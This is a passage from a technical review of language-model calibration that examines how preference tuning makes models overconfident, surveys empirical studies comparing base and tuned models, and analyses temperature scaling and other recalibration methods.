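Such lopsided pairs are common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's share for one of them was usually close to 0 or 1. They suspect response length is the cause, since the probability of a text shrinks roughly exponentially with its length. A smaller $\beta$ makes the imbalance worse because the raters' odds are raised to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a preference of 60 to 40 becomes about 58 to 1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, 2026) makes the more general point that under weak penalties the target distribution is itself concentrated, whichever algorithm is used to approach it.

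Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to calibration in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that after tuning on a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the model's share for $y_w$ typically exceeds the share of people who prefer it. They say this tendency to favour one option generalises to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

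This hypothesis is reasonable but unproven. The inequality does not follow from the 2024 formula. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives an excess only if the reference model already favoured $y_w$. If the reference model had given $y_w$ a share of 30%, a 60% majority of raters would raise that share to 39%, which is still below 60%. Extending the argument from pairs of responses to answer letters also requires an empirical claim about how networks generalise, because the optimum for one prompt implies nothing about the optimum for another.

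The 2024 paper proposes a modified penalty whose optimum reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, so an answer that 60% of raters prefer gets 60% of the probability. This would prevent preference collapse, but it would produce calibrated answers only if the share of raters who prefer an answer happened to equal the chance that the answer is right.

### Between the formula and a trained network

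In practice, training does not reach $\pi^*$. Dymetman distinguishes two causes, which are that the network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ and that gradient methods may fail to find the best distribution it can represent.

He illustrates this with a model small enough to compute exactly. It writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and receives a reward of 1 if the first token equals the last, as it does in nine of the 27 possible sequences. As $\beta$ shrinks, the ideal optimum approaches the base model restricted to those nine, with their relative probabilities intact. The policy in training chooses each token based only on the previous one, so its choice of the last token cannot depend directly on the first. It can succeed reliably only if the middle token determines the first, as when all three are the same, or if the first and last tokens never vary. At $\beta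 = 0.2$ it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it puts 97% on just one of them. The ideal distribution gives about half its probability to the six other valid sequences. A policy that could represent the ideal distribution exactly also collapsed under gradient training when $\beta$ was small.

A trained model can thus be considerably sharper than the formula implies. It can also be less sharp, because developers often stop training while the model is still near its starting point. The formula shows which way reward training pushes a model, but it is a poor basis for predicting how overconfident a given model will be.

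The formula also describes only outputs, and many different networks could produce the same $\pi^*$. One might compute the base model's probabilities in its middle layers and add the effect of the reward just before the output, which would fit the reporting explanation. Another might no longer compute the base probabilities anywhere, which would fit the loss explanation. Every derivation above applies to both networks.

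*Verbalized Sampling* hints that much of what a base model learns may survive preference tuning. A tuned model that tells the same coffee joke five times can produce five different ones if the prompt asks for five jokes with their probabilities. In creative writing, such prompts recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity with no further training. That result concerns variety among acceptable responses, and a model could keep all of that variety yet lose the ability to tell which of its factual answers are likely to be wrong.

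## Token and answer probabilities before and after tuning

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated, but it doesn't predict this for models tuned on rewards. Researchers can test this by asking a base model and its tuned version the same questions. In most of these comparisons, tuning makes the model more overconfident, but the results differ on which stage of training is responsible and, in a few cases, on whether calibration gets worse at all.

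### The first calibration curves

Kadavath and colleagues drew calibration curves for base models with up to 52 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest model's curves lay close to the diagonal on a wide range of tasks. Calibration improved with model size, and it was better when the prompt contained a few solved examples (few-shot prompting) than when it contained only the question (zero-shot).

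However, accuracy and calibration both got markedly worse when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". This may be because a model can normally compare the options with each other, but has to reject all the others to choose "none of the above". If that phrase replaced Ngerulmud in the Palau question, Koror would be the most plausible name left, and a model that tends to pick plausible names would choose it.

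The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after tuning. On a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, the base model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 and the tuned model's was 0.074.

OpenAI scored the probability of every option, including the ones the model rejected, and this makes 0.074 worse than it looks. Suppose a model with accuracy $a$ always puts all its probability on one option. The gap for its chosen options is $1-a$. Each of the other three has a probability of zero but is right $(1-a)/3$ of the time, so

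$$\mathrm{ECE} = \tfrac14(1-a) + \tfrac34\cdot\frac{1-a}{3} = \frac{1-a}{2}.$$

GPT-4 answered about 86% of MMLU correctly, so complete certainty in every answer would give a calibration error of about 0.14. If its accuracy on the tested subset was similar, the tuned model's error of 0.074 was about half that. OpenAI published no curve for the model after instruction tuning alone, so its plot doesn't show which stage caused the change.

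### Uncertainty about the answer and about its format

A multiple-choice probability can be low for two reasons, which He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separate. The model may be unsure which option is right, or it may be unlikely to begin its reply with a letter at all. They write the probability of a reply $y$ to a question $x$ as

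$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x),$$

where $F$ is the format of the reply. Suppose a base model has a 30% chance of answering the Palau question with a letter, and otherwise starts a sentence or adds another question. If it would choose B in 70% of its lettered replies, the probability of "B" as the next token is only 21%. The model looks badly underconfident, although its uncertainty about the answer may be perfectly calibrated.

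He et al. tested Llama and Llama 2 base models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, along with the tuned models Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, on seven tasks. With zero-shot prompts, the base models assigned little total probability to the answer letters and had high expected calibration error (ECE). Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised that total and lowered ECE. Changing the expected reply from "B" to "(B)" had a similar effect, because much of the uncertainty about format then falls on the opening bracket, and the probabilities of the letters after it reflect the choice of answer more closely.

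The tuned models readily answered with a letter and were overconfident with or without examples, so format can't explain their overconfidence. If anything, a zero-shot test that ignores the distinction makes the base model look worse than it is and understates the harm from tuning. He and colleagues conclude that tuning destroys the calibrated distribution, because examples in the prompt could not restore it. That conclusion is too strong, since rescaling the logits might still recover a distribution that prompting can't.

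To find out which kind of uncertainty matters, about the answer or about its format, He and colleagues trained Llama 7B on an artificial task in which the model picks the option that contains a given English word. Some versions of the training changed only the format. With DPO, for example, the preferred and rejected replies chose the same option, but one read "(A)" and the other "It's (A)". Other versions trained the choice of letter, either alone or together with the format. They then tested the models on MMLU, which is unrelated to the training task.

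Training on format alone left accuracy, confidence and ECE close to those of the base model with few-shot prompts. Training on the choice of answer made the model overconfident on MMLU, most of all with DPO. Instruction tuning on the choice also caused overconfidence, even though it uses log loss. This is compatible with the theory, because log loss rewards calibration only on the training data. The training task had easy, unambiguous answers, so near-certainty was well calibrated there, and the model seems to have remained nearly certain on harder questions.

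### Free-form answers in more than 650 tests

Nakkiran and colleagues measured sampled-answer confidence, which doesn't require lettered options. They tested base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two factual datasets, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after a chain of thought. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 replies to each question.

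Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every test, whether they wrote one word or a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, larger models are better calibrated. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that ECE on MMLU fell steadily with size across eight Pythia base models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, although all scored barely above chance. The larger models had learned to assign lower probabilities to answers that were effectively guesses. Small models may therefore be well calibrated on free-form questions they can answer but poorly calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions, where they do little better than guess.

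The tuned models were mostly overconfident. Chain-of-thought answers were an exception, which the theory allows. On GSM8K, both base and tuned models were underconfident after reasoning. Their most common answer was almost always right, but the share of sampled answers that agreed with it was well below their accuracy. On the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems, base models were again underconfident, but tuned models were overconfident.

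Nakkiran and colleagues also ran the adapter test of their theory on five Qwen2.5 base models, using all three answer styles on GSM8K. The models were well calibrated where the adapter could predict their answers from the question alone. The adapters did worst on chain-of-thought answers and on full-sentence answers from the smallest model, and calibration was poor in those cases too. This supports the proposed mechanism, though 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset are a limited test.

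### Training and the chat template

The tuned models in those experiments received their prompts in a chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns. Base models don't use one, so comparing tuned models with base models mixes the effect of training with that of the template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated these effects by testing tuned models on MMLU with and without the template. The table gives ECE computed from the probabilities of the answer letters.

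| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template | Accuracy, base → tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 63% → 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74% → 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 68% → 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81% → 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49% → 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73% → 74% |

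Training raised ECE by 0.13 on average, and the template added another 0.03. Both increased ECE in all six models. Accuracy also rose, so the tuned models' overconfidence was not due to a drop in accuracy. Training also worsened the calibration of P(True) in all six models, but the template worsened it in three and improved it in the other three.

The figures for Gemma 3 4B are extreme. With the template, its ECE of 0.421 and its Brier score of 0.416 both nearly equal its error rate of 0.419, which is what happens when a model gives its top answer a probability close to 1 on almost every question. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, but averaging over them could not produce such a high Brier score at 58% accuracy, so these numbers evidently cover only the top answer. They are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 0.074.)

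The small differences in the table are less reliable. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues list are multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test had only 285 questions. With that few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of around 0.05 by chance. That would explain most of the base models' error, but not the rises of 0.1 or more in the Qwen and Gemma models. The results also include no measure of discrimination, so they fit the reporting explanation and the loss explanation equally well.

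### Cases where tuning seems to help

Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, found that ECE fell after tuning for some combinations of model and task. Examples include OLMo 7B and Qwen 72B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, and Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions in MMLU. Whether calibration improved depended on how they extracted and scored the confidence.

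They extracted confidence in three ways. The first adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each option's text, the second uses only the least probable token, and the third uses the probability of the option's letter, as in the studies above. Length and wording affect the two text-based methods but not the third. Options can also overlap heavily. In one MMLU question, for example, the four answers are masses that differ only in the power of ten. The second method is meant to focus on the part where the options differ.

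Oh and Hwang compared ECE with static calibration error (SCE), which checks the probabilities of all options, one option position at a time, and averages the calibration gaps. A model's probabilities for its top answers can be about right on average while its probabilities for the alternatives are wrong, so SCE can rise while ECE falls.

Under the first method, SCE rose or barely changed in the cases where ECE fell. Under the second, SCE fell in a few cases, by about 6% for Mistral 7B on two tasks and by 1% to 3% for Llama 3 8B on the same two. With answer letters, SCE rose for every model on every task.

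Oh and Hwang call this last combination the strictest and conclude that tuning consistently harms calibration. The letters don't overlap and all have the same length, which is a reason to prefer them regardless of the results. Without such a reason, choosing one combination out of several after seeing the results would normally be a weak basis for the claim. Tuned models were also worse calibrated than base models even though the tests were zero-shot, the setting in which He and colleagues found base models to be worst calibrated. But results from the other methods show that the harm is clearest in the probability of choosing an option and can disappear in the probability of writing it out.

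### Which stage does the harm

Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to instruction tuning. They trained LLaMA 7B on equal amounts of data from either Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, or English conversations written by volunteers for the OpenAssistant project. They measured calibration on next-token prediction, on the names of entities in Wikipedia text, and on MMLU. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. Training on the OpenAssistant data harmed it less, and after one pass through that data the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, though its calibration worsened with further passes.

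When Zhu and colleagues trained the Alpaca model further with RLHF, ECE hardly changed. This is surprising given what the reward objective does to a model's probabilities, and other comparisons contradict it. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three related models: the base model Mistral 7B and two tuned versions from the Zephyr series, one with instruction tuning only and one that also had DPO. The DPO model was much worse calibrated than the other two. On MMLU with answer letters, He and colleagues similarly found that confidence stayed flat during instruction tuning and jumped with DPO.

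In a third set of results, calibration worsened at every stage of tuning. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested the open model Olmo2 7B, using the checkpoints its developers released after each stage. On TriviaQA, ECE was 0.163 after instruction tuning, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The base model was better calibrated than all three, although the paper shows this only in a plot.

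| Study | Models | Confidence | After instruction tuning | After later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | Next token or answer letter | Worse, especially with Alpaca | Little change with RLHF |
| He and colleagues | LLaMA 7B and its AlpacaFarm versions | Answer letter | Confidence rises | Rises further with RLHF |
| He and colleagues | Mistral 7B and Zephyr | Answer letter | Calibration preserved | Confidence jumps with DPO |
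| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral 7B and Zephyr | Agreement of samples | Much better than after DPO | Much worse with DPO |
| Tan and colleagues | Olmo2 7B | Mean token probability | Worse | Worse again at both stages |

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues applied RLHF through LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA kept the growth in ECE between passes to around 0.001, so it may have limited the effect of RLHF as well. They also started from a model that tuning on Alpaca had already made overconfident. The AlpacaFarm models in He and colleagues' comparison had the same base and the same reinforcement learning algorithm, but their confidence kept rising. Zhu and colleagues' result therefore shows that light RLHF can leave calibration unchanged, but not that RLHF is harmless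 in general.

The effect of instruction tuning seems to depend on the data. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca harms calibration more because its examples, generated from only 175 seed tasks, are so alike. Zephyr's instruction data were also written by a chatbot but left calibration intact, so generated text can't be the whole problem. The difference might come from the variety of the data, the base model or the amount of training. The artificial task of He and colleagues suggests that how often the training data show the model confidently choosing an answer also matters.

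The Olmo2 figures are harder to interpret because Tan and colleagues average the probabilities of all tokens in the answer. For "Ngerulmud", split into four pieces as before, the average is 0.875, although the first piece, which largely settles the answer, had a probability of only 0.6. Tuning that makes a model's wording more uniform would raise this average without changing its confidence in the facts. Some of the increase after instruction tuning may therefore reflect changes in format. The ECE of a score based on agreement between ten samples instead fell over the three checkpoints, from 0.258 to 0.197 and then 0.191. That score is a rescaled entropy, not a probability, so the absolute ECE values mean little, but the trend shows that the ranking of the stages by calibration can depend on how confidence is measured.

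ECE can also vary more between tasks than between training stages. Using the same averaging method, Tan and colleagues measured an ECE for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct of 0.11 on MMLU, 0.17 on TriviaQA and 0.53 on SQuAD questions without their passages. ECE differs by only 0.016 between the DPO and final Olmo2 models, and a slight drop in accuracy on TriviaQA would be enough to produce that difference.

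The best-supported reading is that preference tuning raises confidence whenever it changes the model substantially, while instruction tuning may or may not raise it. The evidence on preference tuning comes mainly from 7-billion-parameter models, and the two Zephyr comparisons are not independent because they concern the same training recipe.

### Polarised probabilities and reasoning models

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) examined the distribution of confidence as well as ECE. They tested up to 20 base, tuned and reasoning models from five developers on multiple-choice questions ranging from school arithmetic to expert science. Many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one answer letter for almost every question, which Müller and colleagues call polarisation. ECE can still be low for a polarised model on an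 easy test, where near-constant high confidence may match the model's accuracy.

Mistral's tuned models were an exception. This is probably because of how the company tunes them rather than because of the base models, since DPO made a Mistral base model overconfident in the Zephyr series.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before the answer, fell into two groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early and ended with polarised probabilities. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 discussed several options as they reasoned, and their final probabilities remained spread out. These models were calibrated about as well as the base models, or better, so extensive reinforcement learning doesn't always produce overconfident token probabilities. Differences in training recipes are the most likely cause, but Müller and colleagues could not test this because the developers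 have not published the details.

Müller and colleagues also had tuned and reasoning models write ten long answers to each prompt and measured how often the conclusions agreed. Agreement tracked accuracy well, even in models with polarised token probabilities. This finding and the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in the sampled answers of tuned models can both hold if a tuned model's answers agree too often overall but still agree more often when they are right, as the reporting explanation predicts. One of the main summaries that Müller and colleagues use is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be perfect even if a model is overconfident by 20 points in every bin.

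Müller and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about the token probabilities themselves. They argue that a polarised model has lost the signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, and that recalibration cannot restore it. This would follow if the probabilities were constant. But answers at 98% and 99.99% fall into the same bin of a calibration plot, and right answers could still tend to have the higher probabilities within that bin.

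## What recalibration by temperature shows and does not show

Temperature scaling, the usual fix for overconfident probabilities, widens small differences between probabilities near 100%. A low expected calibration error (ECE) after scaling is not enough to show that tuning only compressed the model's uncertainty without losing information.

### Fitting one number

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

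$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

Choosing $T$ normally requires questions with known answers. The standard choice minimises the average log loss of the right answers $y_i$ over $n$ such questions. Setting the derivative with respect to $1/T$ to zero gives

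$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{y_i}(x_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k p_k^{(T)}(x_i)\, z_k(x_i).$$

The left side is the average logit of the correct answers, and the right side is the average that the scaled probabilities predict. Fitting $T$ makes these two averages equal, but it doesn't make accuracy equal confidence at every confidence level, so some calibration error can remain even on the questions used to fit $T$.

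P(True) and stated confidence give one number $c$ for one answer, with only two outcomes, right and wrong. For these the formula becomes

$$c^{(T)} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right).$$

No positive $T$ can move such a confidence across 50%. If a model is always 95% confident but right only 40% of the time, even a very large $T$ only lowers its confidence to about 50%, which is still ten points too high.

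The best-known success of the method is a short experiment by Kadavath and colleagues on a model tuned by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor, but setting $T = 2.5$ largely fixed it on three different evaluations. This is what we would expect if tuning had simply raised the model's probabilities to the power of 2.5, as in the worked example of typicality bias. They also mention that, on tests of gender bias, RLHF models had scored much like a base model at a lower temperature, which is consistent with this explanation. However, they warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can repair.

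### A perfect repair with nothing behind it

Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. With $T = 7.3$, the two-outcome formula turns every 95% into 60%, and ECE falls from 0.35 to zero. AUROC stays at 0.5, as for Model A in the ten-answer example. Whoever fitted $T$ used the answer key to measure how often the model was right, then adjusted its confidence to match.

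For the same reason, Luo, Wu and colleagues argue in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) that calibration is not enough for systems that answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. Training can also produce a calibrated but useless model. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a calibration penalty alone, it drifted towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy on four-option questions.

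The Brier score helps to show whether a recalibrated model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Confidence that always equals the overall accuracy $a$ gives a score of $a(1-a)$, so a model that scores clearly below this must separate some right answers from wrong ones. A higher score is ambiguous, as with Model C.

A single temperature that works on several tasks is stronger evidence than one fitted separately to each. Suppose the model that is always 95% confident gets an easier task, on which it is right 80% of the time. The old $T$ of 7.3 still turns 95% into 60%, which is now 20 points too low, and the right value would be 2.1. If one temperature suits tasks of different difficulty, the model must be more confident on the easier ones. Kadavath and colleagues' temperature worked on three evaluations, so their model's confidence is unlikely to have been constant, unless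 the model happened to be equally accurate on all three.

Even so, the model might distinguish only easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose it gives 73% to every answer on the hard task and 97% to every answer on the easy one. Then $T = 2.5$ produces 60% and 80%, which exactly match its accuracy on the two tasks, but AUROC within each task is still 0.5. To rule this out, one has to compare AUROC within each task with the base model's. If they are about the same, and one temperature also corrects the probabilities on every task, tuning probably did little more than scale up the logits.

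Kadavath and colleagues' experiment provides only part of this evidence. Their calibration charts generally put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, so a curve that follows the diagonal over a wide range implies some discrimination. But the charts also include the options the model rejected. A model could correctly assign probabilities near 5% to many rejected options and still be unable to tell which of its chosen answers are wrong.

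### When rescaling preserves the ranking

For a single yes-or-no confidence, the scaled value rises whenever the original value rises, so the ranking of answers does not change and AUROC is the same for any $T$.

With several options, as the power-law example showed, rescaling can change the order of confidences between questions. This happens because the top probability also depends on how the remainder is divided. If $d_j$ is the gap between the top logit and that of option $j$, then

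$$p_{\text{top}}^{(T)} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{-d_j/T}}.$$

The closest competing answer dominates this sum at a low temperature, but at a high temperature all the competing answers matter, including those with tiny probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, a tuned model's AUROC is therefore worth comparing with its base model's both before and after scaling.

### Temperatures that do not transfer

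Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each of four question-answering datasets and tested it on the other three. ECE was on average 0.089 higher on a new dataset than on the one used for fitting. Across this model and two others, the largest increase was 0.216. They attribute the increase to the labels, because fitting adjusts $T$ to the accuracy on one dataset and accuracy differs on the others.

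Xiao and colleagues found that transfer also varies between models. They fitted temperatures on a mix of general exam, medical and elementary science questions, then tested them on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. For Vicuna 7B, ECE fell from 0.142 to 0.060 on the mix and from 0.085 to 0.022 on ARC. Olmo2 7B improved about as much on the mix, from 0.156 to 0.067, but only from 0.133 to 0.116 on ARC. Tuning can't have sharpened the probabilities of such models uniformly, or the same temperature would have suited both sets of questions.

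Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, suggest that a single temperature may be too restrictive. They give each token $k$ its own temperature $\tau_k$ and offset $l_k$, so that its probability is proportional to $\exp(z_k/\tau_k + l_k)$, and fine-tune the model together with these parameters. An offset can cancel a constant preference for the letter A, which no temperature can do, but not a preference for the answer Koror when it appears under different letters on different questions.

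A temperature can also fail on the dataset it was fitted on. Tian and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA. For each dataset, they fitted $T$ on one fifth of the questions and measured ECE on the rest, using each fifth in turn for fitting. The table gives ECE before and after scaling. The first three columns of results are for agreement among ten sampled answers, and the last is for a probability that the model states with its answer.

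| Model | TriviaQA, samples | SciQ, samples | TruthfulQA, samples | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 → 0.097 | 0.256 → 0.180 | 0.451 → 0.317 | 0.389 → 0.256 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.067 | 0.219 → 0.165 | 0.445 → 0.334 | 0.350 → 0.156 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.079 | 0.216 → 0.149 | 0.432 → 0.304 | 0.440 → 0.134 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.089 | 0.181 → 0.176 | 0.409 → 0.368 | 0.345 → 0.115 |
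| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 → 0.124 | 0.266 → 0.189 | 0.405 → 0.361 | 0.386 → 0.172 |

On TruthfulQA, sampled-answer confidence remained badly calibrated in all five models. This looks like the damage Kadavath and colleagues warned about, but the sampling probably explains part of it. Ten samples are often unanimous, which gives an estimated confidence of exactly 100%, and no temperature can change that estimate. For ChatGPT's P(True), which Tian and colleagues also estimated from samples, scaling only moved ECE from 0.164 to 0.159 on TriviaQA and from 0.470 to 0.471 on TruthfulQA. Stated confidence has this problem only when the model writes "100%", and scaling improved its calibration much more.

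In Tan and colleagues' own temperature-scaling baseline, scaling reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 0.341 to 0.090 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.257 to 0.226 on MMLU. They fitted a separate $T$ for each dataset, using the correctness of the model's answers on the whole training set. They list 98,843 training questions for MMLU, but the benchmark itself has fewer than 16,000 questions, nearly all of them in the test set, so most of the training questions must come from elsewhere. If Qwen2.5 was more accurate on those, the fitted $T$ would be too small for MMLU. This can't fully explain the result, because the same procedure worked well for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.031.

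### A separate temperature for every token

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that RLHF distorts different kinds of tokens to different degrees. The tokens that carry the answer are a small part of most text, so a single temperature fitted to all tokens may suit them badly. Their method adds one transformer layer that reads the model's last hidden state and sets a new temperature for each token. They trained this layer on GPT-4's responses to general instructions. The loss rewarded confidence in the model's top token where it matched the response, and otherwise pushed the model towards equal probabilities across the whole vocabulary.

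For Llama 2 7B Chat on MMLU, ECE was 0.298 without scaling, 0.270 with a single temperature and 0.125 with adaptive temperatures. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 0.507, 0.492 and 0.197. These results understate how well a single temperature can work, because Xie and colleagues fitted it on the same general instructions as the adaptive temperatures, not on exam questions. Much of the gain also came from the loss function. With ordinary log loss, adaptive temperatures reduced ECE on MMLU only to 0.226.

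The Brier scores for this layer are more mixed. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B Chat was right 47% of the time, so a constant confidence of 47% would score 0.249. Adaptive scaling did better, at 0.227, so the adjusted confidence did distinguish right from wrong answers to some extent. On TruthfulQA, the model was right 32% of the time, and a constant confidence of 32% would score 0.218. Adaptive scaling scored 0.264, which is worse, even though it cut ECE by more than half.

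Adaptive temperatures never reorder the candidates for the next token, but they can arbitrarily reorder the model's confidence across questions. Their success therefore doesn't show that the original probabilities had the right order. It does suggest that the hidden state contains some indication of where the model is overconfident. Giving every vocabulary item its own fixed scale and offset, without using the hidden state, worsened calibration, raising the same model's ECE on MMLU to 0.324.

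### Errors that cancel

Any method that adjusts confidence using only the confidence itself must give two answers with equal confidence the same adjusted value. Suppose a base model gives 80% to its answers about history and 60% to its answers about chemistry, is right exactly that often, and faces equal numbers of both. After tuning, it gives 70% to every answer, while its accuracy in each subject stays the same. ECE is zero before and after, so temperature scaling has no calibration error to correct. But AUROC has fallen from 0.62 to 0.50, because the model's confidence is no longer higher in history, where it is more accurate.

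Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such cancellations without deciding on topics in advance. They estimate

$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,],$$

where $f$ is the model's confidence and $Y$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if not. A negative $\delta$ means overconfidence on inputs like $x$. Since one outcome says little about one question, they train a small network to place questions with similar calibration errors near each other, then average the errors among neighbours. They used training questions as the neighbours and tested the result on new ones.

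They applied this to twelve models on four datasets, which gives 48 combinations, and compared the overall calibration error with the error in two regions they found, one overconfident and one underconfident. In 18 combinations, the error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region contained 41% of the test questions on average. Temperature scaling improved calibration overall but often worsened it on questions where the model had been well calibrated.

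All twelve were base models, so tuning didn't cause these hidden errors. A temperature that returns a tuned model to its base model's ECE may restore the same hidden errors, or it may hide new ones that tuning introduced. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also found that in several model families, the larger models' errors varied more between inputs.

### Calibratable and non-calibratable regimes

Xiao and colleagues ask when further training can restore calibration without reducing accuracy. They define a target model as the most accurate one among those with zero ECE, and call its accuracy $a^*$ the threshold. A model with accuracy $a$ below $a^*$ is in the calibratable regime, where the bounds are

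$$0 \le \mathrm{ECE} \le 2(a^* - a).$$

A model whose accuracy is above the threshold $a^*$ is in the non-calibratable regime, where ECE must be greater than zero. For example, if $a^*$ is 60%, a model with 50% accuracy could become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, but one with 70% accuracy could not. The upper bound doesn't hold for every model, but Xiao and colleagues regard models that exceed it as poorly trained and easy to bring back within it.

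The impossibility above the threshold follows directly from the definition of $a^*$, and it can't apply to recalibration in general. If a model is right 85% of the time, replacing the probability of its chosen answer with 85% every time eliminates the calibration error in its top confidence without changing its accuracy. The threshold more plausibly describes what a given network reaches through fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues leave open how to find it for a particular architecture.

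The experiments by Xiao and colleagues loosely fit the distinction. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Tulu, a DPO model, on the answers to 3,000 labelled questions reduced its ECE from 0.195 to 0.024, whereas temperature scaling had left it at 0.113. Accuracy rose from 62% to 64% with the fine-tuning. Results for the other three models were similar, which is why Xiao and colleagues place preference-tuned models in the calibratable regime. When they also trained the Tulu model to predict the text of the questions, accuracy rose to 83%, but ECE was 0.090 despite an explicit calibration penalty.

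Further fine-tuning can make preference-tuned models well calibrated again without losing accuracy. This doesn't show that the models had kept the base model's uncertainty, because the further fine-tuning changes millions of weights using an answer key and could supply new information.

### The base model as the answer key

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, choose $T$ without labelled answers. They make the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's, as measured by KL divergence. When they chose $T$ this way using all questions, the tuned model became underconfident.

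The problem arises with questions on which the two models choose different answers. Suppose the tuned model chooses Koror, while its base model gives Koror 30% and Ngerulmud 70%. With only these two options, no temperature can lower the tuned model's probability for Koror below 50%, so the closest match is an even split and the best $T$ is infinite. Such questions raise the shared temperature. Luo and colleagues state that the best $T$ is infinite whenever the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of options. This is true for two options but not always for more. For example, if the tuned model's logits for four options are 10, 9.9, 0 and 0, and the base model gives the first two options 20% and 80%, a temperature of 1 fits far better than an infinite one.

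Even if the tuned model's confidence matched the base model's exactly, the tuned model would still be miscalibrated, because the base model's confidence reflects the accuracy of its own answers, which are worse. If the models disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the tuned model is right half the time and the base model 30% of the time, the tuned model ends up underconfident by 4 points overall.

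Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), therefore fits $T$ only on questions where both models choose the same answer:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0} \sum_{x\,:\,\text{same answer}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\|\,p^{(T)}_{\text{tuned}}(x)\big).$$

On MMLU, DACA reduced the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B Instruct over the 57 subjects from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.097 for a temperature fitted to labelled answers. For Llama 3 70B Instruct, DACA reduced it from 0.129 to 0.078, compared with 0.084 for the labelled method. The labelled method had only a small validation set for each subject, so these results don't show that labels are inferior. With about 250 test questions per subject, chance could also account for a good part of the remaining error.

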